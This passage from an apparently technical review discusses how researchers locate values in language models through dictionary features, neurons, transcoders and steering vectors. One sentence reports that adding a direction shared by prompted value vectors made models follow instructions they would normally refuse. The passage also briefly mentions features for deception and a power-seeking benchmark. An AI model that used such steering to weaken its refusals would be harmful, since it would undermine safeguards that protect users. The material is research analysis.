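The features clearly affected the text, at least for the first two traits, but they may have changed something narrower than a trait. One passage steered towards conscientiousness describes staring at "spreadsheets and spreadsheets, like it's some kind of therapy". A judge would easily pick it as the more conscientious text, but it shows writing about orderly work more than it shows reliability. Courtis and Hu acknowledge that using the language of a trait is not the same as having more of it in the psychological sense. They didn't measure how steering one trait affected the other four, but they expect some effect because their dictionary doesn't remove all polysemanticity.

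### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The autoencoder's loss rewards short descriptions, which needn't match the features that the model uses. In the worked example, the model has separate features for tradition and legal boilerplate. Suppose the dictionary has room for a fourth feature that points along $(2.2, 0.4)$, the activation for the traditional contract. That vector has length 2.24, so the new feature alone can describe it with an activation of 2.14 after the threshold. The loss is then

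$$0.01 + 0.2 \times 2.14 \approx 0.44,$$

which beats the 0.58 from using the two correct features. If such contracts are common enough, training will favour a "traditional contract" feature and an encoder that keeps the tradition feature silent on them.

Absorption occurs when a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. In the related problem of splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, it might replace a single feature for tradition with separate features for ancestral customs, religious holidays and respect for elders. Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large a dictionary must be before the concept gets its own feature.

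Absorption is a problem for anyone studying a value, because the tradition feature would still look right wherever it fired. Its strongest examples would all concern tradition, so it could pass a test of specificity. A researcher would find the missing holidays only by starting from text that expresses tradition and checking where the feature did not fire.

Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small research model, from three random starting points. Fewer than 2% of the features appeared in all three by a strict standard that compared both reading weights and directions. Adding a small penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights raised the share to about 35%.

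That improvement is partly due to a smaller dictionary. At the setting Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 features alive, while the number of reproducible features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would give much of the same benefit.

They also steered with randomly chosen features and asked a language model whether the output moved towards each feature's description. It did in 6.3% of cases without the penalty and 13.0% with it. The second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, which had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8%. Pythia-70M is tiny, and larger models may give more stable dictionaries. Still, a researcher who finds a feature for tradition should at least train a second dictionary and check whether the feature appears again.

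### Near-random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

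The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which matters if features for values are rare. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's frequency from a range between about 0.0003% and 6% of inputs, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. If recovery had depended only on frequency, the three weaker types would have missed every feature present on less than about 3% of inputs. They would have missed a feature for tradition present on 1% of inputs, which the fourth type would have found. The cutoffs are specific to this small artificial setting, but the preference for common features follows from the loss, because reconstructing a rare feature reduces it only slightly.

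Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained autoencoders with ones whose training they had deliberately restricted. In the most successful restricted version, every feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The results of their main comparisons, mostly on Google's Gemma-2-2B, are below.

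| Measure | Trained dictionary | Near-random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activation from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from selected features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions described as "near-random" can still learn more than the name suggests. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The restricted dictionary's directions could therefore have moved quite far towards real features. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions does help. But even with frozen directions, the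 best single feature could identify a concept with 70% accuracy in one setting, the same as in a trained dictionary.

They attribute that result partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Activation contrast has the same problem with neurons. Anyone who searches 73,728 features for the one that best separates traditional from untraditional text will find one that separates them to some degree. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of autoencoders. Researchers looking for a value feature should therefore run the same search in a random dictionary and report how much better the trained one does.

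### When a feature fires and what it does

A feature's label usually comes from the text that activates it most strongly. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used such text to label a feature in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer", because it fires when the model denies having thoughts or feelings. They added different amounts of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered questions such as whether it is sentient.

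| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature reduced disclaimers, which should not happen if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model began to write in a contemplative voice about thought and self-examination. Some of this change was the text breaking down, since only 12 of the 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Steering a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B by a moderate negative amount gave a cleaner result, with text nearly as varied as normal. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of replies, while a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%.

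Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. The screen can't show that such switches are rare, because steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style. Researchers studying values should test features at several strengths, since a feature labelled "tradition" might make answers more respectful of custom at one strength and only old-fashioned in style at another.

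They also steered with three features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three produced recipes with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched strength. Steering with five other sets of three features damaged the text in other ways but never produced these codes.

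Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for sensible content, which seems too strong. The combined edit was about 60% as long as the residual-stream vector and was applied whether or not the features were active. For a recipe, such an edit pushes the vector far away from philosophy, which is different from removing philosophy from it. The experiment does show that features with apparently clear labels can have joint effects that we wouldn't predict from any of the labels.

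A feature may also support an operation, such as copying, that acts on whatever the prompt supplies. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes such features. Similarly, a feature that helps the model stay in character would make it more traditional when the character is traditional and more rebellious when the character is a rebel. In a study that used only traditional characters, the feature would look like a tradition feature. Templeton and colleagues pointed to the same gap between text and behaviour when they warned that, for their deception features, knowing about lies is different from lying.

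### Steering benchmarks and better labels

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) tests how well different methods can bring a named concept into a model's replies. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, a language model scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores 2 on the first two measures and 1 on the concept gets $3/(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero. Simple baselines beat autoencoder features, and prompting beat every other method by a wide margin.

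Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that poor labels caused much of this failure. Wu and colleagues had used labels that a language model wrote for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that the features' activity predicted best, and kept the top 50 pairs. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

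With these changes, features on several forums performed about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. They closed most of the gap with prompting in how well they included the concept, but prompting still scored better overall. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage", which fits this pattern because steering adds the concept but makes the rest of the reply worse. They also found that choosing features by their effect on the output improved the results only modestly. Good labels based on activation alone predicted the effects fairly well.

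This result is encouraging, but it seems to conflict with the disclaimer result, perhaps because the concepts are of different kinds. Baseball is a topic, and a feature that fires on text about baseball can plausibly produce more of it, whereas a disclaimer is a way of answering. A value is more like a disclaimer, since a reply can mention tradition in every sentence without siding with it in a dilemma. Such a reply would still get the top score on AxBench for including the concept.

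Jørgensen and Hansen also search for features that have a good label, whatever that label is, while a researcher who wants to study a value such as tradition starts with the label and needs the dictionary to contain a feature for it. Success with the 50 best matches shows that some features do what their labels suggest, but doesn't show that a particular value has such a feature.

### Is there a tradition feature?

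Suppose a researcher finds a feature that fires on traditional text and makes the model's answers more traditional. The effect on the answers is a finding about the model, because the steering formula uses only the direction $d_i$ and the effect would remain if the researcher discarded the dictionary. But the feature's boundaries, and whether it counts as one feature or six, depend heavily on the dictionary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work by Leask and colleagues (2025) showing that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionary sizes. The researcher can therefore defend calling it "a direction that makes answers more traditional" more easily than calling it "the tradition feature".

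The evidence favours treating a broad value as a family of features. Care contains separate features for physical and emotional suffering, and Courtis and Hu's search selected between 13 and 39 features for each personality trait. These numbers don't measure how many parts a trait has in the model, because a dictionary of a different size would have given different numbers. Yu and colleagues used ten features per foundation, but they chose that number themselves.

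Feature splitting alone is consistent with Schwartz's view that the number of values is a matter of convenience. Feature absorption is a more serious problem, because a feature that is supposed to cover a whole value fails to activate on some examples of that value.

A family of related features may be more stable across dictionaries than any single feature in it. Two dictionaries could span the same plane with pairs of directions rotated 45 degrees from each other, so that each feature has a cosine of only 0.71 with its best match in the other dictionary. To test this for tradition, researchers could use the same texts to select a family of features from each of several dictionaries, then measure how much of each feature's direction lies in the space spanned by the other families. Random families of the same size would provide the baseline. High overlap between the selected families would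 be much better evidence of something in the model than a single feature with a convincing label.

The family of features would still have to pass a coverage test, in which researchers subtract its contributions from the residual stream instead of removing neurons. If the value survives, it may remain in narrow features that absorbed part of it, or in the portion of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. For Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, that portion was up to 35% of the variance.

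## The renewed case for neurons

Researchers turned to dictionary features largely because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to be useful units. In recent studies that compared the two directly, neurons did much better than that belief would suggest. Most of the evidence comes from grammar, factual recall and arithmetic, so it may not carry over to values.

### Small circuits made of neurons

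A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", but "has" if the sentence starts with "The secretary".

Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the right verb and the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average activation over a dataset and measure $m$ again. The circuit's faithfulness is

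$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the units inside the circuit set to their averages and the others left alone. Despite the name, a low completeness score is good. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because none of the preference should remain once the circuit is gone.

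Suppose $m$ is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 0.8, its completeness is 0.2, so the units outside it can still produce a fifth of the preference. Completeness works much like the behavioural half of a coverage test. However, when the units are neurons, attention keeps running throughout, and any preference it produces without the neurons' help cancels out of both formulas.

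Earlier comparisons had mostly set dictionary features against the MLP's output, the 4,096 numbers that each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. Those numbers are not neurons. If only one neuron mattered for a task, a circuit of activations would need one unit, but a circuit of outputs might need thousands, because a neuron usually contributes to nearly every coordinate of the stream. When Arora and colleagues measured activations instead of outputs, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity privileges the neurons' axes but not the output's.

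Circuits built from neurons were still somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features until Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored each unit's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the contrasting one, and averages the effect on $m$ along the way. The replacement, RelP, holds parts of the model's nonlinear operations fixed at their current values, so that one backward pass can estimate each unit's contribution. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on sentences not used to choose them. That is about as few units as the autoencoder circuit used, and under 0.05% of the model's neurons. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

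Some circuits also contain neurons with recognisable functions. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were important when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

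But a neuron can be important to a task without being specific to it. In a larger agreement circuit of 500 units, the automatic description of the neuron with the fourth-highest score at the subject noun mentions chemical production processes for positive activations and French words such as "pourrait" ("could") for negative ones. Automatic descriptions are often poor, so this isn't proof of polysemanticity. Even so, faithfulness and completeness wouldn't penalise a neuron for being polysemantic, because both are measured only on sentences that test agreement.

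### Neurons on the dictionary benchmarks

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran neurons through tests designed for dictionaries. They treated each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its output direction as the feature's direction. In one version, they kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, which makes neurons as sparse as dictionary features. Two of the results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B are below. Probing accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can identify properties such as sentiment from the units. Absorption measures how much a simple concept is split across several units, and lower is better.

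| Units | Probing accuracy | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| All neurons | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.837 | 0.002 |

Neurons did about as well as the autoencoder on probing and better on absorption. But a model with random weights did nearly as well, so the scores reflect the weakness of the tests more than the quality of neurons. Ye and colleagues also inspected units by hand and found meaningful concepts among neurons almost as easily as among autoencoder features, which is somewhat better evidence.

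Ye and colleagues then compared transcoder features with the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. Most features had no close counterpart among the neurons, and they suspected that many of these features were artefacts of the transcoder. The next study examined the features that do have a counterpart.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

For a gated neuron, as in Llama and Gemma models, let $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is well above zero, the activation is close to the product

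$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

A large positive activation therefore needs a large $g + u$, and a large negative one needs a large $g - u$. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each neuron as two units, one for each sign, each with its own reading direction. ValueLocate's selection rule doesn't show what a neuron does when its activation is strongly negative.

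Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading weights and output direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as the others. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

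The share depends a lot on the model and the threshold. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, neuron features averaged between 14% and 59% of active features in the second half of each model, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Su and colleagues found most of their value neurons around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. In the transcoder for that model, neuron features averaged 24% of active features in the first half and 34% in the second.

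Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each dictionary had about a million features, of which about 22,000 recurred in the second run, including 10,500 neuron features. About nine in ten neuron features recurred, compared with about one in a hundred of the rest. We would expect the opposite if neurons were an arbitrary way to divide up the layer's computation.

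The result was less clear with a different training method, which produced a dictionary of 262,000 features. Of these, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the best reason in the study to think that transcoders find something real beyond the neurons.

Their test of faithfulness differs from Arora and colleagues'. It asks whether the transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does. The MLP's response is a matrix, the Jacobian, with one term per neuron:

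$$J = \sum_k w_{\text{out},k}\,(\nabla a_k)^\top$$

Here $\nabla a_k$ describes how the activation of neuron $k$ changes with the input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, but the other features together reached only about 0.05.

The test somewhat favours neuron features, because each reproduces one term of the sum. But a feature that represented a real combination of neurons should partly match several terms, and the low score suggests that most of the other features don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only small changes, so these features may still predict the effects of larger edits better.

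### The strongest activations and the rest

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the interpretability of neurons and transcoder features using sort evaluations. A language model reads ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then matches a further passage to one of the two units. Chance accuracy is 50%. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

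Even a good score is weak evidence that a neuron is specific. A neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent" would be easy to tell apart from one that responds to commas and French verbs, although both are polysemantic. The drop across the wider range is more informative, and it fits the BERT study's warning that a neuron's top examples can hide much of what it responds to.

One neuron in Gemma 3 4B responds to "red", "transparent", and words such as "display" and "visibility". Shabalin and Piotrowski found it while tracing how the model translates the Russian word for "red". Two other neurons were active on the same word: one responds to colours in general, and the other to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". No neuron stood for red alone. However, one of their transcoders had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The output directions of two of these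 features were close to weighted sums of four neurons' directions. This supports the original case for dictionaries, because the layer represented the concept through a combination of neurons.

For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished the pair from passages containing only one of its words. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that activated these units most strongly contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in practically none for neurons. Yet the neurons still distinguished the pairs very well, with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A neuron can therefore help separate two prepared sets of text while responding most strongly to something else. Value-neuron searches also compare prepared sets of text, so they could easily select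 such neurons.

Not all transcoders reach 75.6%. In Qwen3-4B, the best transcoder reached 21.7% and an ordinary one 2.6%, against 0.6% for neurons. Neurons reached 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs per layer and uses only a few of them on each token. Neurons may therefore be better units in some recent architectures than in the models that most value-neuron studies have examined.

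### Training models to have readable neurons

Polysemanticity also depends on how researchers train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

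One circuit of 12 units closes a string with the correct quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies it as single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Even in these models, some neurons took part in several unrelated tasks. The method also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to produce an equally capable model, so researchers can't yet use it to learn much about the neurons of a large chat model.

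Researchers also dispute whether the pruned circuits show what the full model does. Pruning searches for any set of units that gives the right answer, so it may assemble a mechanism that the full model never uses. In one replication, pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit had about 30 units and was right over 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten units. Some units also responded to different things in the pruned model than in the full one.

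Gao and colleagues accept that setting units to their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but they also show that deleting their circuits badly damages performance on the tasks. This criticism applies less to the circuits of Arora and colleagues, who rank neurons one at a time by estimated importance instead of searching for a set that works. But they also judge a circuit by setting nearly all other neurons to their averages, which puts the model in a state that would never occur in normal use.

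### From grammar to values

The distress experiment on Gemma 3 27B is the closest this work comes to studying a disposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the model impossible puzzles and had the user reject its first two answers. By the third answer, a language-model judge rated the model's distress at 5 or more out of 10 in 62.5% of conversations, compared with 10% for first answers. They subtracted the average activations for calm answers from those for distressed ones to get a distress direction, then traced which later neurons that direction acted on. They used Claude Haiku to review each neuron's strongest examples and kept the 41 neurons that looked relevant.

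They then multiplied the output directions of these neurons by −4, so that each neuron pushed the stream the opposite way and four times as hard. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks, one for knowledge and one for truthfulness, stayed the same to three decimal places.

It is impressive that editing 41 of the model's 1.3 million neurons had this effect without harming its general abilities. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the effect is specific to distress, but the benchmarks can't show that, since they don't measure other emotions, politeness or willingness to admit mistakes. Several of the neurons respond to apologies, and at least one of these directly promotes words such as "apologize". The edit may therefore have removed much of the language of distress, which would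 lower the judge's rating even if the model's reaction to failure stayed the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no comparison with random neurons. Like other steering edits, this one can't show what share of the distress these neurons normally produce.

Distress under repeated rejection is also a reaction to one kind of situation, whereas a value should hold across many. Subject-verb agreement is even less like a value, because every example has a correct one-word answer. To use Arora and colleagues' method on tradition, researchers could write dilemmas that end in a choice between two words and trace a circuit for each dilemma. Suppose 200 neurons account for the choice in a dilemma about selling a family farm, and a different 200 account for the choice in a dilemma about a wedding. Both circuits could have perfect faithfulness and completeness, yet neither would store the value of tradition.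 This is a real possibility, given the evidence that personality neurons vary with the topic.

Arora and colleagues' work on user attributes shows a related problem, which is that a neuron can contribute to an answer without being specific to it. They gave the model a user's description of their habits, such as lifting weights, and traced how it filled in the user's gender in an invented biography. One neuron that passed their cutoff for "female" contributed 6.9% of the output score when the answer was female and 5.8% when it was not.

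There is now less reason to think that networks spread each feature so widely that no small set of neurons could account for a behaviour. About 200 neurons account for subject-verb agreement, and much of what transcoders reliably learn in late layers copies individual neurons. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss a value-neuron study just because it uses neurons. It is still unknown whether a small set could account for a value, because the successes so far are on much narrower tasks.

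The premise that neurons respond to unrelated things still holds, at least outside their strongest activations. This matters for ValueLocate, which counts weak and strong responses equally. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest neurons on each token and treating positive and negative activations separately. Repeating the search for value neurons this way would take little compute and would show whether the selected neurons respond to the value when they fire most strongly or only differ slightly in how often they fire at all.

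## Using linear value directions as the unit

With neurons and dictionary features, researchers search a long list of units for the ones related to a value. To find a value direction, they instead compute it from text that expresses the value and text that does not.

This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts approximately as directions or small groups of directions. Han and colleagues adopt it for values because other researchers had already found directions for personality traits and emotions. The hypothesis could still hold for some concepts and fail for others, so a direction that works for politeness is little evidence that one will work for tradition.

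### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method is a difference in means. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one layer. If $\mu_+$ is its average over text that expresses the value and $\mu_-$ its average over text that does not, the value direction is

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

The alternative is to train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. The probe estimates the probability that a text expresses the value as

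$$P(V \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels. The weights $w$ then serve as the direction.

The two methods can give quite different vectors. If the activations for both kinds of text form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best probe is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Suppose the first coordinate of $h$ is higher by 1 on average for traditional text but also varies with formality, while the second coordinate tracks only formality. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$. The best probe points along $(1, -0.8)$, because subtracting the second coordinate removes much of the variation due to formality. The probe classifies 80% of texts correctly, compared with 69% for the difference in means. But steering with the probe's direction would also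 make the model less formal, even though formality is unrelated to tradition here.

To steer, researchers add the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \to h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ weakens the value. Researchers call the method contrastive activation addition (CAA) when the vector is a difference in means over contrasting pairs of texts.

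The best direction for detecting a value isn't necessarily the best for changing it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, probes for values classified responses accurately, with an F1 score of about 0.95, but steering with the probes' weights moved questionnaire scores only about two-thirds as far as steering with differences in means. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar result by Frising and Balcells, whose directions for the Big Five personality traits worked well as probes but less well for steering.

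### Why polysemantic neurons matter less

The residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have added to it, and averaging preserves sums. A difference in means therefore splits exactly into contributions from individual neurons:

$$v = \sum_k \Delta m_k\, w_{\text{out},k} + (\text{attention and the starting vector})$$

The sum runs over all neurons up to the chosen layer, and $\Delta m_k$ is the difference in neuron $k$'s average activation between the two kinds of text. The formula allows the value to depend on many neurons, none of which has to respond only to that value.

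Suppose 400 neurons each add one unit along a tradition direction and three units along some other direction, and these other directions are unrelated to one another. Each neuron's output has a cosine of only 0.32 with the tradition direction. When all 400 fire, the tradition parts add up to 400 units, while the other parts mostly cancel, leaving about 60. The sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the tradition direction, although every neuron is polysemantic.

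A value direction thus avoids the objection that single neurons respond to several things. It may also avoid much of the objection from distributed coding, since it can combine any number of neurons. But the direction can overlap with those of other features, as in the earlier example where a probe for tradition also responded to legal boilerplate. A researcher can also compute a difference in means between any two sets of texts, even randomly chosen ones, so obtaining a vector is not evidence that the model represents the value.

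### Values with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues extracted two vectors, one intrinsic and one prompted, for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. They had the model answer 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots under two conditions. In the intrinsic condition, the model received no instruction about values. In the prompted condition, a system prompt (an instruction that applies to the whole conversation) told it to prioritise the value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses in each condition by whether they expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time. The vector for each condition is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

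To see how far these overlap, they removed from each vector the part that lies along the other. For the intrinsic vector, what remains is

$$v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\, v_{\text{prompt}},$$

which is at right angles to the prompted vector. The table shows how much each vector raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the ten values. The first six columns are for Schwartz's questionnaire on its six-point scale, and the last is the average over the same five languages for free-form answers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

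| Vector added | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean | Average | Free-form average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with prompted part removed | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.28 | −0.58 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, with intrinsic part removed | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 0.52 |

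The vectors came from English text, so their effect in other languages is good evidence that they capture more than English vocabulary. But the effect depends on the model and the strength $\alpha$. In Llama-3.1-8B, both vectors raised the questionnaire score in all five languages at $\alpha = 2$, but at $\alpha = 4$ the prompted vector lowered it by 1.71 points in Chinese. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, both vectors raised the English score but lowered the Korean score by about 1.6 points.

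Han and colleagues also chose the layer and strength using the questionnaire itself, so the scores are probably somewhat better than they would be on a fresh test. They accepted a loss of up to five points on a general knowledge test.

A more independent check used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that measures power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the power vectors raised its power-seeking score by 7% to 11%, and steering with the benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%. These effects are small but in the expected direction, and a general tendency to agree with questionnaire items couldn't easily explain them.

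On the questionnaire, removing the overlap between the two vectors reduced the intrinsic vector's effect by 73% and the prompted vector's by 27%. The removal leaves the same fraction of each vector's length, so a change in relative length doesn't explain the difference. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vectors carry additional information, which would explain why they steer more strongly.

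With free-form answers, however, both vectors lost about half their effect. The extra content in the prompted vectors therefore seems to affect ratings on a fixed scale much more than it affects what the model writes, which is a reason to doubt that this content represents the value.

In the free-form results, each remaining vector is at right angles to one that raises the same score, yet it still raises that score by about half a point. If both effects reflect the value, a single direction doesn't capture all of it.

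### What all the prompted vectors share

To find out what prompting adds, Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector. The ten resulting vectors had an average cosine of 0.476 with one another. Unrelated directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the ten differences have a lot in common, even across values as different as power and benevolence.

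Suppose each difference is the sum of a part shared by all ten values and a part specific to one value, with the specific parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. If the ten differences have equal lengths, the cosine between any two equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A cosine of 0.476 would then mean that nearly half of what prompting adds, measured by squared length, does not depend on which value the prompt names.

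The common part may be a tendency to follow instructions, given how the directions were extracted. In the prompted condition, every response comes after an instruction to prioritise the value, so the responses that express the value are also the ones that obeyed. The difference in means therefore can't separate valuing tradition from obeying an instruction to value tradition. Adding the common direction made models more willing to follow instructions, including some they would normally refuse, but not reliably better at carrying them out.

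The intrinsic condition avoids this problem because it has no instruction about values to obey. But the common part could also come partly from the intrinsic vectors, since subtracting them would introduce anything all ten share. The effect on compliance makes the first explanation more convincing.

Prompted vectors also produce a narrower vocabulary than intrinsic ones. Answers steered towards achievement with the prompted vector often contained "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the intrinsic vector led to words such as "work" and "project". To check whether this was because the prompts name the value, Han and colleagues extracted vectors with prompts that only describe the behaviour, and the words these vectors promoted were almost as concentrated. A judge could mistake this vocabulary for a stronger commitment to the value.

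### Finding the neurons behind a direction

Han and colleagues then looked for neurons that contribute to the vectors. For each value, they measured how much of a neuron's output direction lies in the plane spanned by the intrinsic and prompted vectors, and kept the top 15%. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 68,800 neurons. They called a neuron "shared" if the part of its output in that plane pointed within 30 degrees of the direction the two vectors have most in common. Amplifying the shared neurons sevenfold in Qwen2.5-7B raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.44 points across the five languages.

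This method selects neurons only by what they add when they fire, whereas ValueLocate's activation contrast is based only on when they fire. In the formula for $v$, a neuron's contribution depends on both. If a neuron's output points exactly along the tradition direction but its activation is the same on traditional and untraditional text, then $\Delta m_k$ is zero and the neuron contributes nothing to the vector, even though editing it would still steer the model.

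The neurons' descriptions suggest that few of them are specific. Only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons had automatically generated descriptions with a recognisable connection to values, depending on the cutoff. The three top-ranked shared neurons for conformity were also the top three for power. Their descriptions mention approval and caution, recurring intervals such as "daily" or "monthly", and reactions of criticism or displeasure. Approval and criticism could plausibly matter to both values, but recurring intervals have no obvious connection to either.

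Some of the descriptions may be wrong, since the tool generated them from each neuron's ten strongest examples. If they are mostly right, the vectors draw largely on neurons that also do other things. That is evidence against calling these neurons a store of values, but not against the vectors.

### Persona vectors

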